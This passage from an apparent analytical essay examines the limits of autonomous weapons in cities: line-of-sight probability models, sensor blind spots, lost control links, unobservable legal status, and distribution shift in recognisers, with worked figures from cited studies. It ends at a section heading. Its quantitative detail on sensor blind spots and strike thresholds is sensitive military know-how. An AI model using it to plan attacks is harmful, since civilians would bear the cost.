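Two newer simulations give noticeably different results. For *Empirical Line-of-Sight Probability Modeling for UAVs in Random Urban Layouts* (2025), Saboor, Cui and colleagues generated 40 random cities for each type of area and layout, placed 5,000 ground points in each city and refitted the formula. For *Cost of Decibel-Domain Averaging of Line-of-Sight States in Aerial Coverage Analysis* (2026), Güvenç built ITU-style cities on a grid and used ray tracing to check whether buildings blocked each line of sight. The table compares them. Saboor and colleagues' column uses their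 grid layout with buildings of varying size, and 30.8° is the angle of an aircraft 300 metres up and 500 metres away.

| Area | Ground built on; buildings per km²; height scale | *a*, *b* as commonly quoted | *P* at 45°, quoted constants | *P* at 45°, Saboor and colleagues' constants | *P* at 30.8°, quoted constants | *P* at 30.8°, ray-traced by Güvenç |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban | 10%; 750; 8 m | 4.88, 0.43 | about 100% | 96% | about 100% | 84% |
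| Urban | 30%; 500; 15 m | 9.61, 0.16 | 97% | 68% | 76% | 49% |
| Dense urban | 50%; 300; 20 m | 12.08, 0.11 | 76% | 50% | 39% | 29% |
| High-rise | 50%; 300; 50 m | 27.23, 0.08 | 13% | 21% | 5% | 8% |

The quoted constants look much too favourable for ordinary urban areas. Güvenç found that they overstate the chance of a clear line of sight by up to 33 percentage points compared with ray tracing, with the largest gap at an angle of 40°. His own refit for the urban case also gives 68 per cent at 45°. He attributes the gap to where the person stands. The ITU formula, which the quoted urban constants follow closely, places the first building half a building-spacing away, but somebody in a real street always has a wall within a street's width, which is about 20 metres in his city. A wall 10 metres away blocks a line at 45° if it is taller than about 10 metres, and about 80 per cent of the buildings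 in the urban model are taller than that.

The newer figures also have weaknesses. Saboor and colleagues tried a more flexible curve as well, which fitted their simulated data better and gives 88, 68, 52 and 28 per cent for the four areas at 45°. In the high-rise case the newer figures are higher than the old one, so the old constants are not always too favourable. Both studies simulated intact cities, but shelling could open some lines of sight and block others with rubble.

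These differences are large enough to change a decision. Suppose a drone views an urban area at 45°, with the same 30 per cent prior and a sensor that shows people in clear view 95 per cent of the time. If any people there would be outdoors, a blank reading leaves a 3 per cent risk that they are present using the constants from the 2016 table, and 13 per cent using the refitted constants from either newer study. The strike limit in the example was 4.8 per cent, so the drone would be allowed to fire only if its designer had used the 2016 constants.

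The formula only approximates a camera's view. A building that blocks a radio signal's direct path also blocks light, so the same geometry applies. But a radio receiver is practically a point, whereas a truck can be half visible, and the models leave out trees, awnings and parked buses. They also cover only people outdoors; Saboor and colleagues deliberately kept their ground points out of buildings. If 80 per cent of a district's residents were at home, a drone at 45° in the urban area would have a clear line to about 14 per cent of them.

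The curve also fails a simple check, because it gives 85 per cent for a drone directly overhead in a high-rise area, where no wall can block a vertical line to a person standing outdoors. Flying overhead does remove most outdoor occlusion (one object blocking a sensor's view of another), but the drone then covers only one street at a time, and roofs still block its view of anything indoors.

An average such as 49 per cent is also easy to misread. Güvenç's main point about radio is that each link is either clear or blocked, so the average describes hardly any actual link. For a camera, 49 per cent means that about half the places in the street are in full view and the rest are out of sight, so a second look from the same angle adds little.

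### Satellite navigation, radar, heat and laser light

Other sensors have different blind spots. The distances worked out here follow from geometry and are not measurements from a particular city.

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from how long signals take to arrive from at least four satellites. In a street, a signal may reach the receiver only after bouncing off a building, and the longer path makes the satellite seem farther away than it is. If the receiver is 15 metres from a tall wall, and the satellite is 45° above the horizon on the opposite side of the street, the reflected signal travels 2 × 15 × cos 45°, or about 21 metres, farther than the direct one. If a building blocks the direct signal, the receiver has only the reflected one. How far this shifts the calculated position depends on the other satellites, but 21 metres is about the width of a street, so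 an error of that size could put the receiver on the wrong side.

A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can often detect a signal that is inconsistent with the others and discard it. Between tall buildings, it has fewer extra satellites. A drone well above the rooftops should have little trouble, so this error matters more for a weapon in its final descent, or for a position that someone in the street sends from a phone.

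Imaging radar works at night and through cloud and smoke, when ordinary cameras may be useless. It points sideways and sorts echoes by distance. The top of a tall building is closer to the aircraft than its base, so its echo appears in the image over the street in front of the building, an effect called layover. The building also casts a shadow behind it, from which no echo returns. For a building of height *h* and a radar beam that slopes down at an angle θ, layover covers *h* · tan θ of the ground and shadow covers *h* / tan θ.

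At 45°, a 20-metre building produces 20 metres of shadow and 20 metres of layover. If a street 20 metres wide runs across the beam between two such buildings, the near building's shadow covers the whole street, and the upper floors of the far building appear in the image where the street should be. Steepening the beam to 60° shortens the shadow to about 12 metres but lengthens the layover to 35, because the two lengths multiplied together always equal the square of the building's height. Streets that run along the beam and wide boulevards are much less obscured. To cover a whole district, the aircraft has to fly past from several directions.

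Most thermal cameras of the kind used on small drones detect heat radiation at wavelengths of roughly 8 to 14 micrometres, which ordinary window glass blocks. The image of a window shows the temperature of the pane and perhaps a faint reflection of the sky. A person standing behind the glass doesn't appear, even though someone with binoculars could see them in daylight.

Lidar measures distance by timing pulses of laser light, usually in the near infrared, and much of that light passes through clear glass. The pulses may return from a wall inside the room, so the pane is missing from the lidar's map. At other angles the glass acts as a mirror, and a person 5 metres in front of a shop window can also produce a false second person 5 metres behind it.

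Combining sensors helps because they miss things for different reasons. A daylight camera can record the person behind glass whom a thermal camera misses, and a thermal camera can find someone in a dark alley. But as with repeated looks, the gain depends on the failures being independent, and a concrete wall blocks daylight cameras, thermal cameras and lidar all at once. Some low-frequency radars can detect movement through certain walls at short range, which would help a team outside the door more than a drone several hundred metres away.

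### Lost radio links

Buildings that hide people from a drone can also cut the drone off from its operator. *Leveraging Explainable AI for 3 D Geometry Based Channel Status Prediction* calls buildings a primary cause of blocked signals between aircraft and the ground in cities. Reflected or bent signals still get through, but with losses of up to 40 decibels, which can leave as little as one ten-thousandth of the power.

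*Efficient 3-D Placement of an Aerial Base Station* gives milder values for most areas. In an urban area, the extra loss is 1 decibel with a clear line of sight and 20 with a blocked one, so a blocked signal arrives about 80 times weaker than an unobstructed one. In a high-rise area, it arrives nearly 1,500 times weaker. These are standard modelling values, and Güvenç, who uses the urban pair, calls them representative and not specific to any site.

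A pilot on the ground is least likely to have a clear line of sight to a drone when it flies low and far away. At a height of 100 metres and a distance of a kilometre, the drone is only 6° above the horizon, and the formula with the quoted urban constants gives a 5 per cent chance of a clear line. A mast, a rooftop antenna or a second drone that relays the signal makes a clear line much more likely, but the formula was made for people in the street and covers none of these.

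A lost link affects supervision as well as flying. Many of the safeguards described for autonomous weapons rely on an operator who watches in real time and can call off a strike. When a drone drops below the rooftops to attack, the link is most likely to fail just when the operator needs it. Software that continues the attack without a link, as Ukrainian last-stage guidance does, lets the drone still hit its target, but nobody can stop the strike if a child runs out from behind a truck.

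### What remains hidden in plain view

Even a perfect picture wouldn't show some of the facts that decide whether a strike is lawful, such as whether a person is a fighter. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base during a war. He loses his protection from attack during the theft if he means to help the other side, but keeps it if he means to sell the weapons for his own gain, and video of the theft could be identical in either case.

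Surrender is also hard to recognise, because a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises his hands may look to a sensor much like one who is about to shoulder it. The white flag has no single agreed meaning. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France read it as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate. A wounded soldier, whose legal status can change within seconds, may lie still, gesture incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for treatment.

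Buildings and vehicles raise the same problem, since many become lawful targets only because of how someone uses them or intends to use them. The ICRC's examples include a hotel that houses troops for a time and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. The bridge's status depends on the enemy's plan, which sensors can't observe directly. A civilian car that soldiers requisition to reach the front can be a target only while they are using it.

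Sharper images can't help distinguish two states that produce the same readings with the same probabilities. In the belief update, *O* is equal for both states and cancels from the ratio of their beliefs, so the reading leaves that ratio unchanged. If 1 per cent of the adults in a street are fighters and fighters look like everyone else, a perfect photograph of one of those adults leaves the probability that the person is a fighter at 1 per cent.

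A better camera can still help when there are visible signs of whether someone is a fighter or a civilian. Suppose 1 per cent of the people in a street are fighters, and 60 per cent of fighters and 1 per cent of civilians carry a rifle openly. Seeing a rifle raises the chance that its owner is a fighter from 1 to 38 per cent. Most people carrying rifles in the street would still be civilians, such as guards or shopkeepers afraid of looters. A sharper image would help the software identify the rifle, but it would not show why the person has it.

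Armed forces can reduce occlusion by using more drones, other angles or different sensors, or by sending a robot indoors. Hidden status and purpose require other evidence, such as intercepted messages, informants, or a week of watching who goes in and out. This limit is more serious for some targets than others. The ICRC treats tanks, military radars and warships as military by nature, so a camera that recognises the shape of a tank provides most of the information needed to judge its legal status. A delivery van carrying ammunition is harder to identify because it may look like any other delivery van.

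The ICRC concludes that software cannot reliably make these judgements, because they depend on context that no set of numbers in a target profile captures. It makes this argument as part of a campaign for a treaty banning autonomous weapons aimed at people, and its paper is a legal analysis that includes no tests of any system. The argument is strong against a weapon that compares its sensor readings with a stored profile. It is weaker against a future system that could also use messages, records and long observation, although any mistakes in those records would mislead the system, as they misled people before the strike on the school in Minab.

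People face the same limit, and the ICRC says that these judgements are already complex for human decision-makers. No soldier can see through a wall or read intentions from a face. But people can often get more evidence. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a robot unsure of its location might sensibly ask for directions or read a map. A soldier at a checkpoint does something similar by calling out a question. An officer can phone a hospital, compare a report with what she knows of the neighbourhood, or wait.

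In principle, engineers could give a machine many of these options, though it would take evidence from combat to show whether machines would then make fewer mistakes than people. A small attack drone has few of them. It can circle until its battery runs low, but it has nobody to ask. In the last seconds of an attack, the remote pilot watching through its camera is not much better off, because he sees the same picture as the software. People have a greater advantage earlier, when someone can still ask a resident of the flats or keep watching until the truck drives away.

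## Out-of-distribution inputs and why cities produce them

Software can mislabel a vehicle in clear view of the camera because the training set contained nothing like it. Another viewpoint or sensor can reveal hidden people, but the software needs different training examples to recognize an unfamiliar vehicle, and nobody can supply those during a flight.

Statisticians describe this problem by comparing two distributions. Let *x* be a sensor input, such as a picture of a vehicle, and *y* its correct label. The training distribution gives the probability of each combination of picture and label in the situations that supplied the training examples. A second distribution gives the same probabilities for the place where the weapon operates. Distribution shift is any difference between them:

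*P*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ(*x*, *y*) ≠ *P*ᵤₛₑ(*x*, *y*)

By a strict definition, distribution shift is almost always present, since no street has exactly the same traffic two weeks in a row. It matters how large the shift is and which part of the distribution has changed. An out-of-distribution input is a single input of a kind that was absent from, or very rare in, the training distribution, so the mix of inputs can change a lot without including any unfamiliar ones.

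### Four ways a street can differ from the training data

The first kind of shift is a change in appearance. Smoke from a burning shop turns a white delivery van grey and blurs its edges, but it is still a van. The distribution of pictures, *P*(*x*), has changed, but the correct label for any given picture, *P*(*y* | *x*), has not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this covariate shift and gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Snow can change the appearance of every vehicle in a city overnight, and dust from rubble can change it for months.

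A city can also contain new kinds of object. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes for driving research. Cityscapes has no class for dogs, so the model cannot correctly label a dog crossing the road. Similarly, a recogniser whose only labels for large vehicles are "truck", "tank" and "artillery" has no separate label for a mobile crane with its boom folded, or for the cement mixer mentioned earlier. Familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions are an intermediate case. Examples include an overturned truck, or people in winter coats when a pedestrian detector was trained on summer images.

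The frequency of each type of object can change even when the objects look the same. Military trucks might make up half the vehicles in the training set but only one in a thousand on a city street. Here *P*(*y*) has changed, but *P*(*x* | *y*), the distribution of images for each type of vehicle, has not.

Finally, the correct label for an object can change while its appearance stays the same, which Hodge and colleagues call concept shift. Suppose that builders own all the white pickups in a city in spring, and the garrison seizes them in summer without repainting them. The correct label changes from "civilian" to "military", and a sharper camera wouldn't help because the trucks look the same.

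The names for these kinds of shift are not standard. Hodge and colleagues use "semantic shift" for changes in the labels, including new classes, while Ferreira and colleagues use it for the overturned truck and the winter coats. The kinds also occur together. After a night of shelling, dust coats the vehicles, and the proportion of military traffic may rise because many residents have left.

Ferreira and colleagues stress that a recogniser can classify an unfamiliar input correctly and a familiar one incorrectly. It may label a lorry "truck" even if it has never processed a picture of that make. The best model in their 2024 survey mislabelled about 9 per cent of the test photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, even though the test and training photographs came from the same source.

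Hodge and colleagues also separate the conditions that designers intend a system to handle from those that its training data cover well. A Chinese road sign is outside the intended conditions of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is within them, but the model may never have learned it if it appears in only a few training images. An army can deal with the first case by forbidding a weapon's use in certain places. The second is harder, because nobody can tell from an order permitting use in "urban areas" which urban objects the training set lacked.

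### When only the frequencies change

As the example of hostile people in a city of 2 million showed, alarms become less reliable when targets are rare. A recogniser's alarms therefore become less reliable when it moves to a place with fewer military vehicles. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of all others. The table applies these rates to 100,000 vehicles in two places. The numbers are illustrative.

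| | Half the vehicles are military | One in 1,000 is military |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 50,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 47,500 | 95 |
| Other vehicles | 50,000 | 99,900 |
| False alarms | 500 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 99% | 9% |
| Share of all vehicles labelled correctly | 97% | 99% |

The recogniser is equally good at telling vehicles apart in both places, and no single picture in the second is unfamiliar. Yet about ten out of eleven alarms there are wrong. The overall accuracy in the last row is misleading on its own, because it rises from 97 to 99 per cent as the alarms become nearly worthless. It rises because almost everything in the street is civilian, and the recogniser is better at identifying civilian vehicles than military ones. To make 99 per cent of alarms in the street correct, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in 100 to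 about one in 100,000.

If they know the new frequency, they can correct the score without retraining the model. In the earlier softmax example, a truck scored 93 per cent for "military", or odds of about 13 to 1. If half the training vehicles were military, and the score was an accurate probability under those conditions, the odds in the second place are 999 times lower, and the corrected probability is 1.3 per cent. A strike rule that requires 90 per cent certainty would then need an uncorrected score of about 99.99 per cent. Neural networks can give wrong answers with high confidence, so their scores are a poor basis for such fine distinctions.

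The correction also depends on knowing how common military vehicles are at that moment. While a convoy is passing, one vehicle in ten might be military, and 91 per cent of alarms would be correct. Half an hour later, the share of correct alarms could be back at 9 per cent. A single setting for the whole city would be wrong in most streets for much of the day. These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that the false-alarm rate from the test range still holds among the cranes, ice-cream vans and other objects in a city.

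### What theory guarantees about a new place

Before sending a recogniser to a city where nobody has tested it, its developers would like a limit on how many errors it can make there. Ben-David and colleagues published such a limit in 2010. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) restates it for a trained classifier *h*:

ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½ *d*(S, T) + λ

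S is the source, meaning the training conditions, and T is the target, which here means the new place and not something to strike. The left side is the share of inputs that *h* gets wrong in the new place. The right side has three parts:

- ε_S(*h*) is the error under training conditions, which an ordinary test set estimates.
- *d*(S, T) is the divergence between the two places. Take any two classifiers of the type the engineers are using, and measure how often they disagree in each place. Half the divergence is the largest difference between those two rates that any pair can produce.
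- λ is the error of the one classifier that does best in both places together, with its two error rates added up.

The proof compares *h* with that best classifier, written *h*\*. In the new place, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is also wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate there can exceed the rate in training by at most half the divergence. In training, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their training errors. Adding these bounds gives the formula, where λ is the sum of *h*\*'s errors in training and in the new place.

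If the three parts are 5, 1 and 2 per cent, the error in the new place can't exceed 8 per cent, and the developers have a useful guarantee. If they are 5, 60 and 4 per cent, the error could be as high as 69 per cent, but it could also be 5, so a high bound doesn't prove that a system will fail. Suppose a recogniser trained in summer flies over snow. Other classifiers of the same type might agree on every summer picture and disagree on every snowy one, which makes half the divergence 100 per cent and the bound useless. But if this recogniser relies on a vehicle's outline and ignores the background, it may do just as well as before. The theorem therefore shows what developers would have to establish before they could promise that a weapon will work, and people who cite it as proof that weapons will fail in cities are misusing it.

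The white pickups show why the last term, λ, matters. If they make up 20 per cent of traffic in both seasons and nothing else changes, the pictures are identical and the divergence is zero. Yet a classifier that made no errors in spring now gets 20 per cent of vehicles wrong. No classifier using only the picture can do well in both seasons, because whichever label it gives the pickups is wrong in one of them. λ is therefore 20 per cent, and the error equals the limit. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) notes that researchers typically assume λ is small but should not ignore it.

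The term λ is also the hardest to measure. Engineers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled pictures, for instance by training a second network to predict which of the two places a picture came from. An army could collect such pictures by flying a camera over the city before an attack. But according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), estimating λ usually takes at least some labelled examples from the new place. To label the pickups, somebody would have to find out who was driving them.

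Even a small bound on a recogniser's error applies only to the average across all inputs. If school buses are 2 per cent of the traffic, the recogniser can mislabel every one and still have an overall error of 2 per cent.

### Why variety leaves gaps in a training set

A larger training set covers more kinds of object, but in a varied place rare kinds keep turning up. I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate how much a sample has missed, which Good published in 1953. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains the question with an urn of coloured balls. After someone has drawn a number of balls, what is the chance that the next has a colour that has not come up yet? The estimate, as *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) sets it out, is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, divided by the number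 of cases:

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ (kinds that appeared once) / (all cases)

If a team photographs 10,000 vehicles in a city and sorts them into 400 kinds, of which 150 appear only once, the estimated chance that the next vehicle is of a kind not yet photographed is 150 / 10,000, or 1.5 per cent. This works because any vehicle in the sample can be treated as the next one and compared with the other 9,999. Its kind is missing from them only if it appeared once, which is true of 150 of the 10,000 vehicles.

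If each vehicle has a 1.5 per cent chance of being of a kind that the sample lacks, and 200 vehicles pass under a drone in an hour, about three of them will be of such a kind, and the chance of at least one is 95 per cent. On a motorway near a military range, the same number of photographs might contain only 40 kinds, two of them just once. The estimated chance for each vehicle would then be 0.02 per cent, and the chance of meeting a new kind in 200 vehicles would be about 4 per cent. The city's figures are higher because it has more rare kinds of vehicle. If a city had 1,000 kinds and all of them were common, the sample would miss almost none.

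*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case expected squared error at about 0.62 divided by the number of cases. For 10,000 vehicles, that is a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points, which is large beside an estimate of 1.5 per cent. The estimate also depends on how the team defines a kind of vehicle. If the team sorted the same vehicles by load and damage as well as by type, thousands of combinations might appear only once and the estimate could exceed 30 per cent. Much of that increase might be harmless, because a recogniser trained on vans and on roof racks may well cope with a van that has a roof rack.

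Moving to another city undermines the method more seriously. The calculation assumes that all the cases, including the next one, are drawn independently from the same distribution. A sample of vehicles from one city doesn't measure how common three-wheeled taxis are in another. If those taxis make up a tenth of the traffic there and the sample contains none, the true chance that the next vehicle is of a new kind is at least 10 per cent, but the formula still gives 1.5 per cent. War can also break the assumption within a single city, if people there start welding steel plates to tractors.

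Video also distorts the estimate, because frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are not independent. The repeated looks from one spot in the example of the truck beside the flats had the same problem. A parked crane that appears in 300 frames counts as 300 cases, so it is no longer recorded as seen once, and the estimate falls towards zero even though the team has filmed only one crane. Developers therefore have to count separate vehicles, places and days, and a large collection of footage may contain few of them.

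### Why data from war are scarce and unrepresentative

Armed forces cannot collect training data from a war that has not happened yet. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argues that an autonomous system performs as intended only if its sensors collect data that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data used to develop it. War makes all of this harder because conditions are harsh and change quickly, and an opponent interferes. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists the most common problems as incomplete data, low-quality data, false data, and discrepancies between development data and the data encountered in use. Walls are one cause of incomplete data, and the discrepancies are called distribution shift.

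*Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023), also written for UNIDIR, attributes the shortage to both physical and bureaucratic causes. Dust, smoke, vibration and camouflage spoil recordings, and opponents jam signals or attack the sensors. In a survey of the US Department of Defense, only 13 per cent of active-duty personnel and 32 per cent of civilian staff thought their agency had the systems to label data effectively. An army may therefore hold a lot of footage but have little it can use to train a model.

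Armed forces also buy drones for missions rather than to build training sets, so the pictures reflect what those missions required. Deng points out that a drone at high altitude records steep views from above, which may be largely useless for training another drone that flies low with its camera pointed sideways. Hodge and colleagues note that, for safety-critical systems in general, some events are too dangerous to record.

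These shortages lead Holland Michel to the report's main conclusion, that autonomous systems will inevitably fail in ways nobody can specify in advance. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* contrasts such failures with those found in testing. If tests show that a targeting camera confuses trees with people, soldiers know to watch for that mistake, but if an infrared sensor first mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for people during an attack, they have no reason to doubt it until after the shooting. The article also describes an October 2020 sales presentation in which a military sensor company showed software that could supposedly distinguish military from civilian vehicles. The video marked a person walking through a car park and a tree as identical targets. This single clip may show an ordinary training fault that has little to do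 with an unfamiliar scene.

Even when nobody can foresee particular failures, the Good-Turing method can estimate the probability of encountering a new kind, provided that conditions stay the same. In a UNIDIR (2021) press release, Holland Michel calls autonomous systems "unique" among weapons because their failures are so varied and unforeseeable, but crews of ordinary weapons also make mistakes that no test predicted. The UNIDIR report is a policy analysis and doesn't measure how often any weapon fails.

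Its account of data scarcity also predates most of the war in Ukraine, where the defence ministry now trains recognition models on its own drone footage. For a country already at war, the quantity of data is probably less of a problem than it was in 2021, but unrepresentative data is still a problem, as the Avengers' early road-camera models showed. Footage from one front also can't show how people will behave in a city that the war has not reached.

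Developers can fill some gaps with synthetic (computer-generated) data. Deng gives the example of people climbing onto their roofs to escape a flood. Few photographs of this exist because it happens rarely, but a simulation can produce thousands of labelled pictures of it. Synthetic pictures work best for gaps that somebody has already noticed, although simulations in which many simulated people react to one another can also produce situations that no programmer wrote down. However, simulations reproduce real-world physics imperfectly, and models trained in them can fail on real observations. *A new take on modeling simulation for improved autonomy*, from the US Defense Department information centre DSIAC, calls this difference the simulation-to-reality gap.

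### Whether a desert would be less familiar

Training data arguably cover cities better than any other setting. People take most of their photographs where they live, and research on driverless cars has added large collections of labelled street scenes. A recogniser trained on these images has processed huge numbers of cars, buses and pedestrians but very few dunes. To illustrate an unfamiliar setting, DSIAC describes a drone that leaves a dense city for the coast.

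Whether a place is unfamiliar to a weapon depends on the weapon's training set, which weapon makers seldom publish. A camera developed in Berlin, for example, might struggle in the Sahara. The premise that city inputs are more likely to be unlike the training examples therefore can't hold for every weapon. It has to rest on how a city at war, seen from a drone, differs from the peaceful streets in training sets.

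One difference is viewpoint. Driving datasets come from cameras mounted on cars, at about the height of a driver's eyes. From the pavement beside a car, the roof is barely visible. In an image taken from a drone on the same side, 60° above the horizon, the roof of a box-shaped car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high takes up about two thirds of the car's image, and the doors and windows fill the rest. Pedestrians appear as heads and shoulders. But viewpoint is the easiest difference to remove, because anyone with permission to fly can photograph a peaceful city from the air. It also affects deserts as much as cities.

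Damage is harder to cover in training images. Peacetime collections show intact buildings and upright vehicles, whereas the war in Gaza damaged most of the buildings there. Pictures from earlier wars help with collapsed concrete, which looks broadly similar in many places, but they help less with what surrounds it, such as local vehicles under rubble or shops that have reopened in tents. War changes a desert's appearance less because there is less to destroy.

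War changes how civilians behave, which is the strongest reason to doubt that a city still resembles a weapon's training data. Families walk down the middle of a road, drivers travel in convoys for safety, and people pile mattresses on their cars. These scenes could look more like military movement than ordinary traffic does, and the correct labels may change within days if fighters start to travel the same way. Civilian traffic data contain few such scenes. An army could add them after the first weeks of fighting, but by then the weapon might have been in use for weeks.

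How quickly training can make a place familiar also matters. A desert may be completely new to a recogniser at first, but it contains few kinds of object, and a modest amount of footage would probably cover most of them. City footage should keep adding kinds that appear only once. A recogniser trained on urban images might therefore handle the average city scene better than the average desert scene, yet still encounter more unfamiliar objects during a month over the city, where more civilians are present. This is an inference from the variety of cities, not a trial result, and the size of the effect on accuracy would have to be measured.

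### Hidden scenes and unfamiliar scenes

Partial observability and distribution shift can occur separately or together. In the table, "fully seen" means the sensors show everything relevant to the decision to strike.

| | Fully seen | Partly seen |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | A type of tank that is common in the training set stands alone in an empty square at noon. | The same type of tank stands beside a block of flats, whose walls hide whether anyone is at home. |
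| **Unfamiliar** | A mobile crane, absent from the training set, crosses the empty square with its boom folded like a gun barrel. | The crane stands beside the flats in thick smoke, and a collapsed awning covers half of it. |

More training pictures of tanks would not show who is in the flats, and a second drone over the square would only give the software another clear picture of a crane it has no label for.

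In the last scene, each problem makes the other worse. The awning leaves a shape that even a recogniser trained on cranes may never have processed. The smoke makes people nearby harder to detect, so a system that still used detection rates from clear air would underestimate the risk when it detected no one, the same error that open-ground rates caused for the truck beside the flats.

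## Measured losses of accuracy in unfamiliar places

Theory gives an upper bound on a recogniser's errors in a new place but doesn't predict the number, so engineers have to measure it. In the cleanest experiment, they train one model on data from one place and another on data from a second place, then test both in the second. The difference between the scores is the accuracy lost by training elsewhere. Testing only the first model, in both places, is easier, but the difference in its scores also reflects any difference in how hard the two places are.

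The scores can measure either recall, the share of real targets a recogniser finds, or precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. If a district contains 100 military trucks and a recogniser raises 80 alarms, of which 60 are correct, its recall is 60 per cent and its precision is 75 per cent. Lower recall means more missed targets, while lower precision means that more of the alarms point at something else, such as a delivery van. Journalists often give a single figure for "accuracy" without saying which it is.

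### German and American cars

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested how well car detectors trained in one place work in another, using five public collections of lidar scans recorded from cars. KITTI was recorded in clear daytime weather in the city and countryside around Karlsruhe, Germany. The others are mostly American: Lyft's comes from Palo Alto, Argoverse from Miami and Pittsburgh, Waymo's from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco, and nuScenes from Boston and Singapore. The team trained the same detector separately on each collection to find each car in a scan and draw a three-dimensional box around it, then tested every version on all five.

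A box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was above 0.7. The overlap is the volume the two boxes share, divided by the volume they cover together. This test is strict enough that a perfectly centred box 12 per cent too small in length, width and height fails, with an overlap of 0.88³, or 0.68. The score, out of 100, is the average precision as the detector accepts less and less confident boxes and so finds more of the cars.

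On nearby cars in plain view, the version trained on Waymo's American data scored 85.3 on other Waymo scans but 13.1 on German scans. The version trained on German data fell about as far, from 82.5 on German scans to 11.9 on Waymo's.

Wang and colleagues traced most of this loss to the size of the boxes. When they tested all the versions in Germany and accepted an overlap below 0.4, the foreign versions did about as well as the German one. The foreign versions had detected the cars but drawn boxes to fit the vehicles in their own training data. The best-selling vehicle was a pickup about 5 metres long in the United States and a Volkswagen Golf about 4 metres long in Germany. When the team corrected the size of each box without changing its centre or direction, the German version's score on Waymo's scans rose from 11.9 to 77.1.

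Nobody has the true sizes in practice, so the team also tried remedies that need less information. In one, they enlarged the cars in the German scans to match the average car size at the destination, then trained the detector further on the altered scans. In another, they trained it further on ten labelled scenes from the destination. The table gives the scores for nearby cars in plain view.

| Tested on | German version, unchanged | After training on resized cars | After training on 10 local scenes | Version trained on local data |
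|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 27.7 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 57.8 |
| nuScenes | 13.3 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 38.1 |
| Waymo | 11.9 | 53.3 | 70.9 | 85.3 |

On Waymo's scans, resizing the cars closed 56 per cent of the gap, and using the ten local scenes closed 80 per cent. On nuScenes, resizing closed only 43 per cent and the local scenes 34 per cent. A cruder correction, which added the average size difference to every box the detector drew, lowered the Argoverse score from 27.7 to 9.0. The detector had already drawn somewhat larger boxes for the larger cars, so the correction made them too large.

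The fall from 85.3 to 11.9 probably overstates the problem for a weapon. A drone that steers towards the centre of a car will hit it even if the software's box is half a metre too short. Size can still matter, because it helps distinguish a military lorry from a pickup. A model trained on vehicles of different sizes could confuse the two, but Wang and colleagues scored only the class "car", so they didn't measure how often this happens.

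The remedy also worked because one measurement, average size, explained much of the loss. An army could look up the dimensions of most military vehicles in reference books, but it has no comparable number for how a street changes when families pile mattresses on their cars and shops reopen in tents.

The datasets differ in lidar, weather and daylight as well as location. Waymo's lidar records about ten times as many points per car as the one used for nuScenes. Waymo's data include Mountain View, which neighbours Palo Alto, yet the version trained in Palo Alto scored 64.7 on Waymo's scans, about 21 points below the locally trained one. Part of that loss may come from the change of lidar.

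Better sensors can also make an unfamiliar place look easier than a familiar one. On a flat plan of the street, which ignores height, the detector trained on nuScenes scored 73.4 on its own data and 89.0 on Lyft's. Scenes from Boston and Singapore were surely closer to its training data than Lyft's scenes from Palo Alto, but Lyft's lidar produced denser scans. Comparing only the two scores would wrongly suggest that the change of city had improved the detector.

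Accuracy fell sharply with distance even in familiar places. The Waymo version, tested on Waymo's own data, scored 87.2 on cars within 30 metres and 41.1 on cars 50 to 70 metres away. A weapon that searches from several hundred metres could therefore make serious errors even in a place it was trained for.

A weapon used in a city would encounter streets like those in these experiments, but its task would be different. The sensors were on cars, the cities were at peace, and nobody was trying to hide the vehicles. A driverless car also doesn't need to identify whether a van belongs to an army.

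### Rain, fog and bright light

Accuracy can also fall without any change of place. In *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024) cut single objects out of driving photographs and trained three kinds of network to locate each object and give it one of seven labels, such as pedestrian, bus or truck. They tested the networks on pictures from other recording set-ups, pictures taken in bad weather, pictures with simulated rain and fog, and unusual cases that the training pictures did not cover.

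In heavy rain, accuracy could fall below 80 per cent and the average error in a box's position could exceed 10 pixels. Heavy rain affected the labels more than the positions, while heavy fog affected the positions more. Heavy rain would therefore probably affect a drone that searches for targets by itself more than one that only tracks a target a person has chosen. The task was easier than searching a street, because each picture was already cropped to a single object.

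Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, tested the effect of brightness alone. They trained a network to steer a simulated car around a track, then made every pixel brighter or darker, on a scale from 0 to 255. The steering stayed usable up to a shift of somewhere between 40 and 80, and had clearly failed at 120. The experiment is too simple to set a limit for a drone camera, but it shows that a model may tolerate a moderate change and then fail at a larger one. A test on a slightly hazy day would not show how well the same model works in thick smoke.

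### Project Maven in desert, jungle and snow

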